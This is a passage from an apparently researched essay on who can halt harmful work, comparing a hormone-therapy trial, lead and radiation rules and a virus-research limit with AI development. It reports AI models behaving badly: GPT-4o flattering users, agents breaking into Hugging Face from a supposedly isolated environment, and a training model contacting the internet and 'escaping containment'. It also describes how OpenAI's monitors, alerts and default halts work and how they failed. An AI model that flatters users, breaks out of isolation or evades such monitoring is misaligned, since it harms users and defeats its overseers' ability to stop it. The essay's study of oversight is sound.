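Crossing the boundary did not stop the trial automatically. The board also considered an overall index of serious outcomes, which pointed toward harm. For every 10,000 women a year, the hormones were associated with 7 more cases of coronary heart disease, 8 more strokes and 8 more blood clots in the lungs, but also with 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. Death rates were about the same in both groups. The board recommended stopping, and the National Heart, Lung and Blood Institute, which funded the trial, made the decision, according to Fred Hutch's *Early end for HRT clinical trial* (2002). A parallel trial of estrogen alone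 continued because its balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain.

A clinician could have taken one patient off the pills, much as a worker can refuse one task, but the grounds for ending the trial came from comparing all 16,608 women, which only the board could do.

Even with pooled data, the board found the decision hard. By late 1999 it had seen small but consistent signs of harm to the heart and blood vessels, though none had crossed a boundary. Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues (2007) recall in *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* that the board deliberated for several years over what to recommend. Meanwhile, it had the investigators tell participants in 2000 and again in 2001 that heart attacks, strokes and blood clots had increased. An AI developer could similarly warn users about a suspected problem before it has enough evidence to withdraw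 a model.

People still argue about the result. In November 2025 the US health department, HHS, described the increase in breast cancer as "statistically non-significant" when it announced that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would start removing its most serious warnings from these drugs. The ordinary analysis narrowly supports that description, putting the increase at 26 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 59 percent. The board had used a test chosen when the trial was designed, which weighted cases by when they occurred and gave much stronger evidence of an increase.

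The halt also had a downside. OPB reported that prescriptions fell sharply among women of all ages, including younger women going through menopause. The average participant was 63, so the results may have put off some younger women for whom the balance of benefits and risks was better. But the board had only recommended ending one trial, and doctors, regulators and journalists had to decide what its findings meant for everyone else. A halt at an AI developer could be overinterpreted in the same way.

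### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

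OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably rewarded agreement because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, even though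 its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI then had to choose between the measurements and the testers' impressions. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

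An A/B test is a kind of randomized trial, and it can detect a small effect if enough people take part. But this one measured whether users were pleased, and a flattering model is good at pleasing users. The hormone trial could have missed the breast cancers in the same way if its designers had only asked women whether they liked their pills. Instead, they named breast cancer beforehand as the main harm to look for and checked every participant for it each year.

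A halt right based on danger would probably not have helped the testers. Someone who thinks a chatbot's tone is slightly off can't claim to expect death or serious injury. A right to delay the launch for a few days while colleagues worked out what was bothering the testers would have been more useful.

OpenAI has moved partly in that direction. It promised to treat behavior problems, such as those involving deception and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models early. But it did not say that a tester could block a launch without management's agreement.

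### From percentages to people

Six months later, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07 percent of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Another 0.15 percent had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these small percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent of users, again about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The three figures can't be added because the same person may appear in more than one.

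The estimates are rough because OpenAI's system has to find rare conversations among an enormous number of ordinary ones, and it flags some people by mistake. OpenAI compared this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The figures also do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many people are suicidal or psychotic for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and some may turn to one because they are already unwell. ChatGPT might make some of them worse and help others. To isolate its effect, OpenAI would need to compare similar groups of people who use different versions of the model or don't use it at all.

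Suppose a new version raised the share of users with signs of suicidal planning from 0.15 to 0.16 percent. Among 800 million users, that would be 80,000 more people a week. An employee who read every conversation of 10,000 users would find about 16 such people instead of 15, and would have no reason to suspect the new version. An A/B test would need roughly 2.4 million users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. OpenAI has enough users to run such a test, but a test with a small number of people would almost certainly miss the increase.

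Even a large test would need a better measure of harm. In the hormone trial, pathology reports confirmed at least 98 percent of the breast cancers. OpenAI mostly measured whether its models' responses followed its own guidelines, and reported 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short. That is probably an improvement, but it doesn't show what happened to users afterward. The clinicians OpenAI asked to judge whether responses were desirable agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

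OpenAI also chose what to count, did the counting and decided what to publish. An independent board modeled on those in medicine could look at the same data before and after each release, with the authority to recommend withdrawing a model. The board would need access to very private conversations, or at least to reliable statistics drawn from them.

One family alleges that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life, according to the Australian Psychological Society. A bereaved family can show a court the chat transcript, which can make its case easier to argue than a breast cancer case. A woman who took hormones cannot show that they caused her cancer, since about 30 of every 38 cases would have happened anyway. But someone who has gradually become lonelier or more suspicious may never connect this with a chatbot. Perez observes that courts can help with online harms only if someone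 recognizes the injury and has the resources to sue. A state can sue on behalf of many people at once, but usually only after the harm has become obvious.

### Psychological harm as a reason to stop work

Australian law clearly allows a worker to stop work because of a danger to mental health. The model work safety law defines health as both physical and psychological. Since 2022, the model regulations have also required employers to manage psychosocial hazards, features of work that may cause psychological harm, such as bullying, excessive demands and exposure to traumatic material.

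Section 84 lets workers stop work over an imminent exposure to a serious risk, so a psychological injury can qualify even if it would develop later. An employee who reviews users' conversations about suicide all day and has begun to have nightmares could refuse to continue if they reasonably believed that another day of this work posed a serious risk to their mental health. They would probably find it harder to show that the risk was serious than that the exposure was imminent, because distressing work affects people very differently.

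The same employee could not use section 84 to protect the people in the conversations, because the section covers only risks to the worker. Australian employers have a separate duty to keep their work from endangering other people, as far as is reasonably practicable. That duty might extend to a chatbot's users, but it doesn't give staff the power to stop work on the users' behalf.

US law is narrower still, because an imminent danger has to threaten death or serious physical harm at a workplace. A user's suicide at home would not qualify because it happens outside the developer's workplace, and a delusion that causes no bodily injury would not qualify even at a workplace.

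A halt right that covered users' mental health would therefore need a new rule defining serious psychological harm. The rule could start with outcomes that clinicians can identify fairly reliably, such as a hospital admission or a suicide attempt. Loneliness and dependence affect more people, but it is much harder to say when they become serious enough to justify withdrawing a product that millions of others find useful.

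### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses, for evidence of how such harms end. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, apply the rules separately to the other 1,400. Removing the 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213.

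For each incident, the models recorded what, if anything, had stopped the AI system and whether a stop would have been possible. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but this was too late to count as a stop.

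Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80 percent. In the other 241, a company, court or government agency usually stopped it. Built-in automatic cutoffs did so in only 32 of them.

Perez then asked what had been missing. In 340 of the 972 incidents, someone could have stopped the system with existing means but did not. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority to require it or the necessary technology did not exist. The missing element depended heavily on the type of harm:

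| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, is Perez's main example of missing authority. Journalists documented a racial skew in its scores, and defendants challenged COMPAS in court. Switching it off would have been technically simple, but the courts that heard the challenges did not order a shutdown, and no other body was responsible for reviewing or suspending the program. COMPAS also illustrates diffuse harm, because a judge looking at one defendant's score could not see the skew. It appeared only when researchers compared thousands of defendants.

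The physical cases include some harms that began in conversation. Of the 51 cases in which the technology was missing, 18 involved chatbots, mostly self-harm or bad medical advice. In these 18, the developer would have needed both the authority to stop the system and a way to recognize a dangerous conversation while it was happening.

The table probably overstates how often the law was the problem. Perez's rules required the models to classify harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as gaps in legal authority. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share across all types of harm would fall from 80 to about 41 percent. That assumption is extreme, since many would probably be legal gaps anyway, but the result clearly depends on how one classifies these harms.

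The two models also disagreed fairly often. They agreed in 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, and in 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Much of that agreement could be chance, because most incidents involved no stop. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the answers in 5. There is no figure for how often they agreed on whether the missing element was legal or technical.

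For diffuse harm, the database is a bigger limitation than the coding because it contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. If a chatbot made a million people slightly more anxious, there might be no incident to record. The finding that 80 percent of harms continued without a stop therefore covers only the more visible harms, and people probably didn't stop the less visible ones more often.

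A halt right would give staff the missing authority in only some of these cases. They could withdraw a chatbot that their own company runs, but they could do much less about a fake video that someone made with the company's software and posted on another company's platform.

### Harm without a decision to halt

In some accounts of the long-term danger, there may be no harmful system to withdraw. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control over their societies even if AI progressed steadily and no AI system tried to seize power.

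Their argument starts from the fact that economies and governments need people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. Companies therefore have reason to make things that ordinary people want, and governments that rely on taxes from workers have reason to keep them fairly satisfied. If AI did most of the work more cheaply, less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to serve them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits could also give its citizens less attention.

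Kulveit and colleagues think each change would make the others harder to reverse. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion. If the government supported displaced workers with payments, those people would depend on it while it depended less on them. The loss of influence could be easy to miss because the economy might be growing quickly.

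It is hard to see where a halt right would apply. A company that replaces a hundred clerks with software has not created an emergency, and if it keeps the clerks, it may lose business to a competitor. Every AI system could be doing just what its owner asked. An engineer who halted a release would delay only one product, and could not honestly say that the release itself would cause a catastrophe.

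Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing AI revenue, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a limit the more money it costs them. They also propose measuring the problem, for instance by tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. These figures could partly serve the purpose that pooled data served in the hormone trial, but a whole society has no placebo group for comparison. They also leave open where the tipping points lie.

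Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different way for small harms to add up. In the accumulative type of risk, many lesser harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the decisive type, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe. To illustrate accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations combine. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

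This version ends with a sudden event, but a halt at that point would not help much. The shock could be one that a healthier society would have survived, and stopping it would leave the earlier damage in place. A limit would have to apply much sooner, to the accumulated harm. Kasirzadeh suggests that experts could set one using historical precedents, risk estimates and continuous monitoring, but does not propose a value.

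Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts treat people as too passive. Jedlička reads them as including only feedback that worsens the danger and as describing societies sliding toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Historically, people have organized against new technologies, argued about what they meant and changed how others used them. Jedlička therefore expects conflict over AI to slow some trends, reverse others and produce abrupt changes that neither account predicts.

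The objection is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, voting and protest, but mainly to argue that AI would make them less effective. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens resisting surveillance, but in that example the government responds with more surveillance. Neither gives much attention to whether resistance might succeed. There are already some signs of resistance inside the industry. Perez notes that in July 2026, 1,293 employees of frontier developers signed a public call for an international ability to control the pace of automated AI development.

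However, Jedlička does not show that opposition would come in time or be aimed at the right things. People organize most readily against a harm they can see, and much of the damage in both accounts would be hard to see as it happened. Jedlička answers that people may react in advance to what they expect AI to do. Such a reaction could lead a government to halt AI development even if no engineer had found a particular model dangerous enough to stop.

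## Halting on a preset limit instead of a visible danger

An engineer who wants to stop work over a danger nobody can see first has to persuade other people that it exists. A company can spare its staff that argument by agreeing beforehand on conditions under which work stops. At least three kinds of condition are in use:

- a measured limit, such as a concentration of lead in a worker's blood;
- a missing safeguard, or an unmet hold point, which is a stage in a job that nobody may pass until someone has completed a named check;
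- an alarm that nobody has shown to be false within a set time.

Under a preset limit, work can stop before anyone has shown that harm is likely. For example, the designers of the 2002 hormone trial fixed statistical boundaries in advance, although crossing one only required the monitoring board to consider stopping.

### Lead in workers' blood

A worker in a smelter or battery plant can absorb a harmful amount of lead while feeling well, so OSHA's 1978 lead standard, 29 CFR 1910.1025, requires employers to act on blood tests rather than wait for symptoms. Employers must offer a test at least every six months to anyone exposed to airborne lead above a set level for more than 30 days a year, and at least every two months once a worker's result reaches 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood.

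If a test shows 60 micrograms or more, the employer arranges a second one within two weeks. If that also shows at least 60, the employer must move the worker to a job with less lead. A lower limit of 50 applies to the average of recent tests, so that a long period of fairly high readings counts too. For example, a worker with readings of 58, 51 and 44 averages 51 and has to move, though no single result reached 60. A worker with readings of 58, 56 and 39 also averages 51 but may stay because the latest result is below 40. Workers return to their old jobs after two consecutive results below 40.

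The employer must maintain the worker's earnings and seniority for up to 18 months. OSHA included this requirement because workers who could lose wages over a high reading might avoid the tests. The industry challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court upheld the pay protection in *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980).

A laboratory produces the number, the rule sets what follows from it, and the employer pays, so nobody at the plant has to be brave for this to work. Workers there are in a much easier position than those at Richmond, where anyone who suspected a bad leak would have had to overrule a manager in an emergency.

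However, removal protects one person and leaves the plant running, so it resembles the right to refuse more than stop-work authority. It also depends on decades of research connecting blood lead with disease, and AI developers have no comparable research connecting a test score with deaths. Developers could more easily copy the pay protection. An evaluator whose bonus depends on a launch date has some reason not to run one more test, much as a smelter worker without pay protection has a reason to skip the clinic.

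### Radiation and hold points

Where there is no agreed numerical limit, people can still check whether the protections are in place. The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear sites such as Hanford, takes this approach in its *Radiological Control* standard, DOE-STD-1098, which gives three reasons for stopping radiological work: the controls are inadequate, people are not applying them, or a hold point has not been satisfied. Supervisors and the technicians who measure radiation and contamination may stop a job for any of these reasons. Other workers may do so through their supervisor.

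Suppose the plan for cutting up an old pipe includes a hold point at which a technician checks the inside for contamination. The cutting doesn't start until the technician has done the check. Nobody has to argue that the pipe is contaminated, and it may well be clean. If someone stops the job because the controls are poor, it resumes only when both the line manager and the head of radiological control agree.

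Stop-work authority is more centralized in hospitals that treat patients with radioactive material. Under a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, 10 CFR 35.24, management must appoint a radiation safety officer, who accepts the responsibility in writing. Management must also give the officer enough authority, time, resources and independence to find problems, get them corrected and "stop unsafe operations". The officer must still judge what is unsafe, but can usually compare what people are doing with a written procedure.

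Of the three triggers, a missing safeguard is probably the most useful for AI. Experts may take weeks to settle whether a model is dangerous, but an engineer can check in minutes whether the monitoring software is on. A hold point requiring OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor would have delayed the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in until the monitor was connected, even if nobody had foreseen what the agents would do.

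However, hold points cover only the safeguards that somebody thought to list, and a listed safeguard can be present but not work. OpenAI's agents were in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, and an engineer checking a list would have ticked that item.

### The tenfold limit on a modified virus

A measured limit can fail when people disagree about what to measure. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied animal viruses, used a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to help fund bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some experiments combined parts of different bat viruses. In 2016 NIH officials questioned whether a combined virus might be more dangerous than the originals. They let the work continue on the condition that, if a modified virus showed more than ten times the growth of the virus it came from, EcoHealth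 would stop all experiments with it and send NIH the data.

In one later experiment, mice infected with a modified virus had far more viral genetic material in their lungs during the first few days than mice infected with the original. Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, wrote to Congress in October 2021 that the mice had also become sicker, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this right away as the grant required. (Tabak added that the viruses in the experiment were too distant genetically to have become the one that causes Covid-19.)

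EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in a routine progress report in April 2018 and that NIH had raised no concern. It also disputed that the virus had crossed the limit. The laboratory had counted copies of the viral genome, which is not the same as measuring infectious virus, and the difference between the two groups of mice had disappeared by the end of the experiment.

The condition set a number but did not specify which measurement counted or on which day. EcoHealth, the organization that would have to stop, was also responsible for interpreting the result. *The Intercept* reported in November 2021 that EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, had proposed the tenfold rule to NIH. The US health department suspended EcoHealth's federal funding in May 2024 and in January 2025 barred it from such funding for five years. The department's complaints went well beyond this experiment,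 and EcoHealth contested them. By then the data were more than five years old, and it was far too late to stop the experiment.

A capability threshold for an AI model leaves similar gaps unless the developer writes down which test counts, how many attempts the model gets, whether its safeguards are on, and who reads the result. Astra, for instance, got a perfect score on known software flaws partly because it had five attempts at each.

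### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer for two reasons. One was the Hugging Face break-in, which was obviously serious. The other was test results for Astra, which had played no part in the break-in.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did after the break-in. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored code execution in a more restricted form fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it planned to release.

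Over a few days of testing in early August, Astra did so well at coding and hacking that on the night of August 6 OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level during development as well as before release. The company so tightened its security requirements for Astra, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the weights, and paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet them.

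This halt depended on both a measured limit and a missing safeguard. The test results raised the level of protection that each job on Astra needed, and a job stopped only if its security fell short of that level. A developer can accept a trigger like that much more readily than one that shuts down a whole project, and its engineers can end the halt themselves by fixing the security.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration.

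OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on August 18. By then it had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tried smaller ones and sought more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. Many Astra jobs were still waiting for their new environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research first. The work had come at "great cost" and delayed the company's research.

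OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, ten days after disclosing the hold. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and that the company considered its safeguards good enough for release. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. The company published the system card two days later, and Fortune (2026) reported on September 8 that the release was under way.

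*Path to Astra* ties the two-week stop to the Hugging Face incident, so a visible accident caused the broadest halt. The capability threshold caused a narrower one, in which work could continue if it met the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* nevertheless presented the August 18 announcement mainly as a response to Astra, and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety. The accident probably also made the narrower halt easier to accept. Nobody can tell how strictly OpenAI would have treated Astra's results if they had arrived in June.

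### Who could have stopped the work

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's posts about August say only that "we" paused, but the framework gave that decision to the leadership. An evaluator could produce the result that led to a halt, and an engineer could argue for one, but the framework gave neither the power to order it.

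The framework therefore spreads the power to stop work much less widely than the offshore rule or the halt right that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed.

OpenAI has since spread the power a little more widely. On September 28 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement is a hold point, much like the one Hastings-Woodhouse had proposed a year earlier. According to the Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone who did not write the document looks for flaws in its argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

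The individual veto is an improvement on consensus because a worried engineer has to convince only one veto holder. The metallurgists at Richmond had to persuade a whole planning group. The guidelines also make the senior leader of a run answerable for the safety case in performance reviews, which gives that leader a personal reason to want a good one. OpenAI was still putting all this into practice when it published the guidelines.

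*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that anyone at OpenAI can propose that the company publicly disclose a safety incident, and that the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. An ordinary employee can therefore propose disclosing a bad training run, but cannot stop the run.

### The 30-minute default halt

One rule from August lets people much closer to the work decide whether to halt it. Under a default halt, work stops unless someone shows within a set time that the alarm is false, which reverses the usual burden of proof. OpenAI applied its default halt to training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. From August 7, it also monitored all other use of Astra with tools.

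Small detectors first examine the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). If a detector finds something suspicious, automated investigators, which use more computing power, review the model's actions, its written reasoning and the order of events. They search for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting the activity.

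If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it sends the highest-priority alert, which pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

By design, a model could keep running for about an hour after the first sign of trouble before the pause. A pause on that schedule would have been quick enough for the Hugging Face break-in, which the monitor would have flagged more than a day ahead. It might be too slow for an agent that can copy and use a password in a few minutes.

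The rule addresses the kind of indecision OpenAI showed in June, when the people on call let a flagged test continue. Under a default halt, believing the problem was not serious would not have been enough to justify continuing. But the same people decide whether they have proved an alert false, so a confident team could still have persuaded itself to continue. Being "expected to pause" is also a weaker safeguard than an automatic pause.

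OpenAI estimated that monitoring on this scale added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored model activity, though the figure varied a lot between jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI does not plan to pass the cost on to customers and has not disclosed how much of its total computing it monitors. If it monitored half, the extra load would be about 10 percent of the total.

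### September 20

The arrangement had a serious test within weeks. On September 20, a research model in a training run that was supposed to be offline sent a message to a chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

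Detection worked very well, especially compared with July, when OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents had broken into another company. But the halt took two and a half hours, five times the limit in the August rule, even though somebody had known about the alert for nearly all of that time. Perhaps the staff assumed that the machine had already dealt with the problem.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 while it looked for the cause and added protections. The halt probably interrupted the large run OpenAI had restarted in August, since it covered the most capable models generally. OpenAI also abandoned training the model that had got out, and the company planned to start again with better alignment.

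The September 28 guidelines include an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. That is sensible protection if an alert arrives when everybody is asleep, but it would not have helped on September 20, when a person acknowledged the alert almost at once. To cover that case, the pause has to start unless someone disproves the alarm, even if someone has acknowledged it.

Two later changes address the failure more directly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system runs on the same computers as the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop button into an experiment. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop too. A failure like the one in September would then halt the run unnecessarily instead of letting it continue unattended.

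The other change removes the waiting period for one kind of alarm. As 日本時事新聞 explains, OpenAI now automatically stops a research job and calls the security staff if monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet. People investigate afterward. Stopping first is reasonable here because there is no good reason for a training run to reach the internet, but it would be harder to justify for vaguer signs of trouble, such as reasoning that sounds deceptive.

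### The cost of a false alarm and of a missed one

Whether a default halt is worthwhile depends on how much loss a needless pause causes compared with a missed danger. If a pause causes a loss of F, missing a real danger causes a loss of M, and the chance that the alarm is real is p, then carrying on has an expected loss of p × M. Pausing has the smaller expected loss whenever p is greater than F / M, assuming the pause prevents the harm.

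Suppose a two-hour pause after an alarm costs a developer $100,000 in idle computers and lost time, and a missed break-in costs $20 million. The developer should pause if the alarm has more than a 1 in 200 chance of being real. Even a team that was 99 percent sure the alarm was false should stop, because carrying on would cost $200,000 on average. With a hundred such alarms a month, stopping for all of them would cost $10 million, and ignoring them would cost $20 million on average.

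At the same hourly rate, a two-week pause would cost $16.8 million, so the alarm would have to be at least 84 percent likely to be real to justify it. These figures are invented, and a disaster could cost far more than $20 million, but they show why it makes sense to require very little evidence for a halt of a few hours and much more for one of several weeks. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal does this by requiring more senior approval for longer pauses.

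A short halt to a training run also loses little work, because engineers can usually restart from a saved copy of the model. The disruption is harder to contain once customers are using the model. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards could mistake legitimate activity for hacking or misbehavior. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this could slow or stop a task unrelated to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool might get a chance to review the flagged action, but a task sent to the model by another company's software would stop. The customers whose tasks are interrupted get little of the benefit, and some of them are defending their own systems against attack.

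Frequent false alarms also do damage that the calculation leaves out. If ninety-nine alerts in a hundred are false, the people on call will get used to finding them false and may need less and less evidence to dismiss one, much as pilots get used to landing from unstable approaches. A developer could guard against this by planting a few realistic alarms and checking whether the teams disproved them properly or dismissed them without enough evidence.

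A missed alarm does the most harm when there is no second chance to catch the problem. A default halt cannot help if nothing sets off the alarm.

### Limits that are unclear

People can agree to stop at a limit and still not know whether they have reached it. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" well-protected systems without giving a number, so a stricter reader could have decided that Astra's attacks on one browser and one operating system were not enough to meet it.

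Anthropic had the same trouble with its own thresholds. In February 2026, it published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and explained that preset capability levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory study of whether a model actually helped people, but the results were unclear, and more capable models had come out by the time the study finished.

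Both companies strengthened protections before they were sure this was necessary. OpenAI tightened security when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, more than three weeks before it confirmed this. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. Developers should have to show that stronger protections are unnecessary before going without them, because if OpenAI had waited for certainty, it would have spent those weeks working on a dangerous model with weak protections.

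The trouble is that "cannot rule out" may soon apply to every new model. If all of them pass the quick tests, the threshold no longer separates the dangerous ones from the rest, and the useful question becomes whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's current policy leans in that direction. It relies more on regular risk reports, in which the company argues from evidence that its protections are adequate, and less on a fixed level of ability that would force it to stop. (The same revision dropped an earlier commitment to pause.)

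In August 2026, a few days before OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need one if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic's safeguards may have been better, but each company was judging its own. An employee who doubted Anthropic's conclusion would have had to dispute the whole report, without a single number to cite.

### Limits that can move

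A company that writes its own limit can also rewrite it, whereas a smelter can't raise its limit for blood lead just because a competitor's is weaker. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. These conditions are worthwhile, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

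OpenAI was also rewriting the framework in August 2026, while using it to decide what to do about Astra. At the end of September, it was still working on a framework to codify the new practices. It had a good reason for the revision, since much of the text dated from 2023, when the dangers were still theoretical. But a developer that revises a limit just as a valuable model reaches it will struggle to convince anyone that the model didn't influence the revision.

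Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and thoroughness of a halt would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was for a company to verify alignment internally. OpenAI set the conditions for restarting its large run, decided it had met them and restarted the run within about a month. The conditions may have been strict, but the restart did not require agreement from anyone outside the company.

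OpenAI has proposed that it and its competitors agree on a series of thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary published on December 1. A company would find it harder to move a limit that its rivals had also accepted. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model. However, the proposal does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass the check, and these details caused the dispute over EcoHealth.

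A regulator could set the limit instead, but might be slow to update it. OSHA's 1978 limits for blood lead were still in force in 2022, when the agency formally asked whether to lower them. Researchers had found harm at much lower levels long before then. A threshold for AI could be out of date within months. One compromise would let a developer tighten a limit immediately but require several months' notice and an outside body's agreement before loosening one. The developer could then respond quickly to a result like Astra's, but could not relax a limit that a finished model had just crossed.

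## What continues after a halt, from copied weights to rival developers

A halt that begins on time can still leave much of the danger in place. The developer still has the model's weights, users keep whatever they have already obtained from it, and other developers can keep building models with the same abilities.

### Shutting down a plant and pausing a training run

Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause a chemical release because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Perez describes layers of protection that back up the operators who shut a plant down in order, from alarms and automatic shutdown to relief valves and physical containment. Automatic shutdown systems are also commonly designed to move the process to a safe state if they lose power or signal.

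Engineers can pause a training run and resume it from a saved copy of the weights. If they save one every hour, a sudden stop wastes at most an hour's work. Refineries let only qualified operators order a shutdown, partly because anyone else might cause an accident, but that reason does not apply to a training run.

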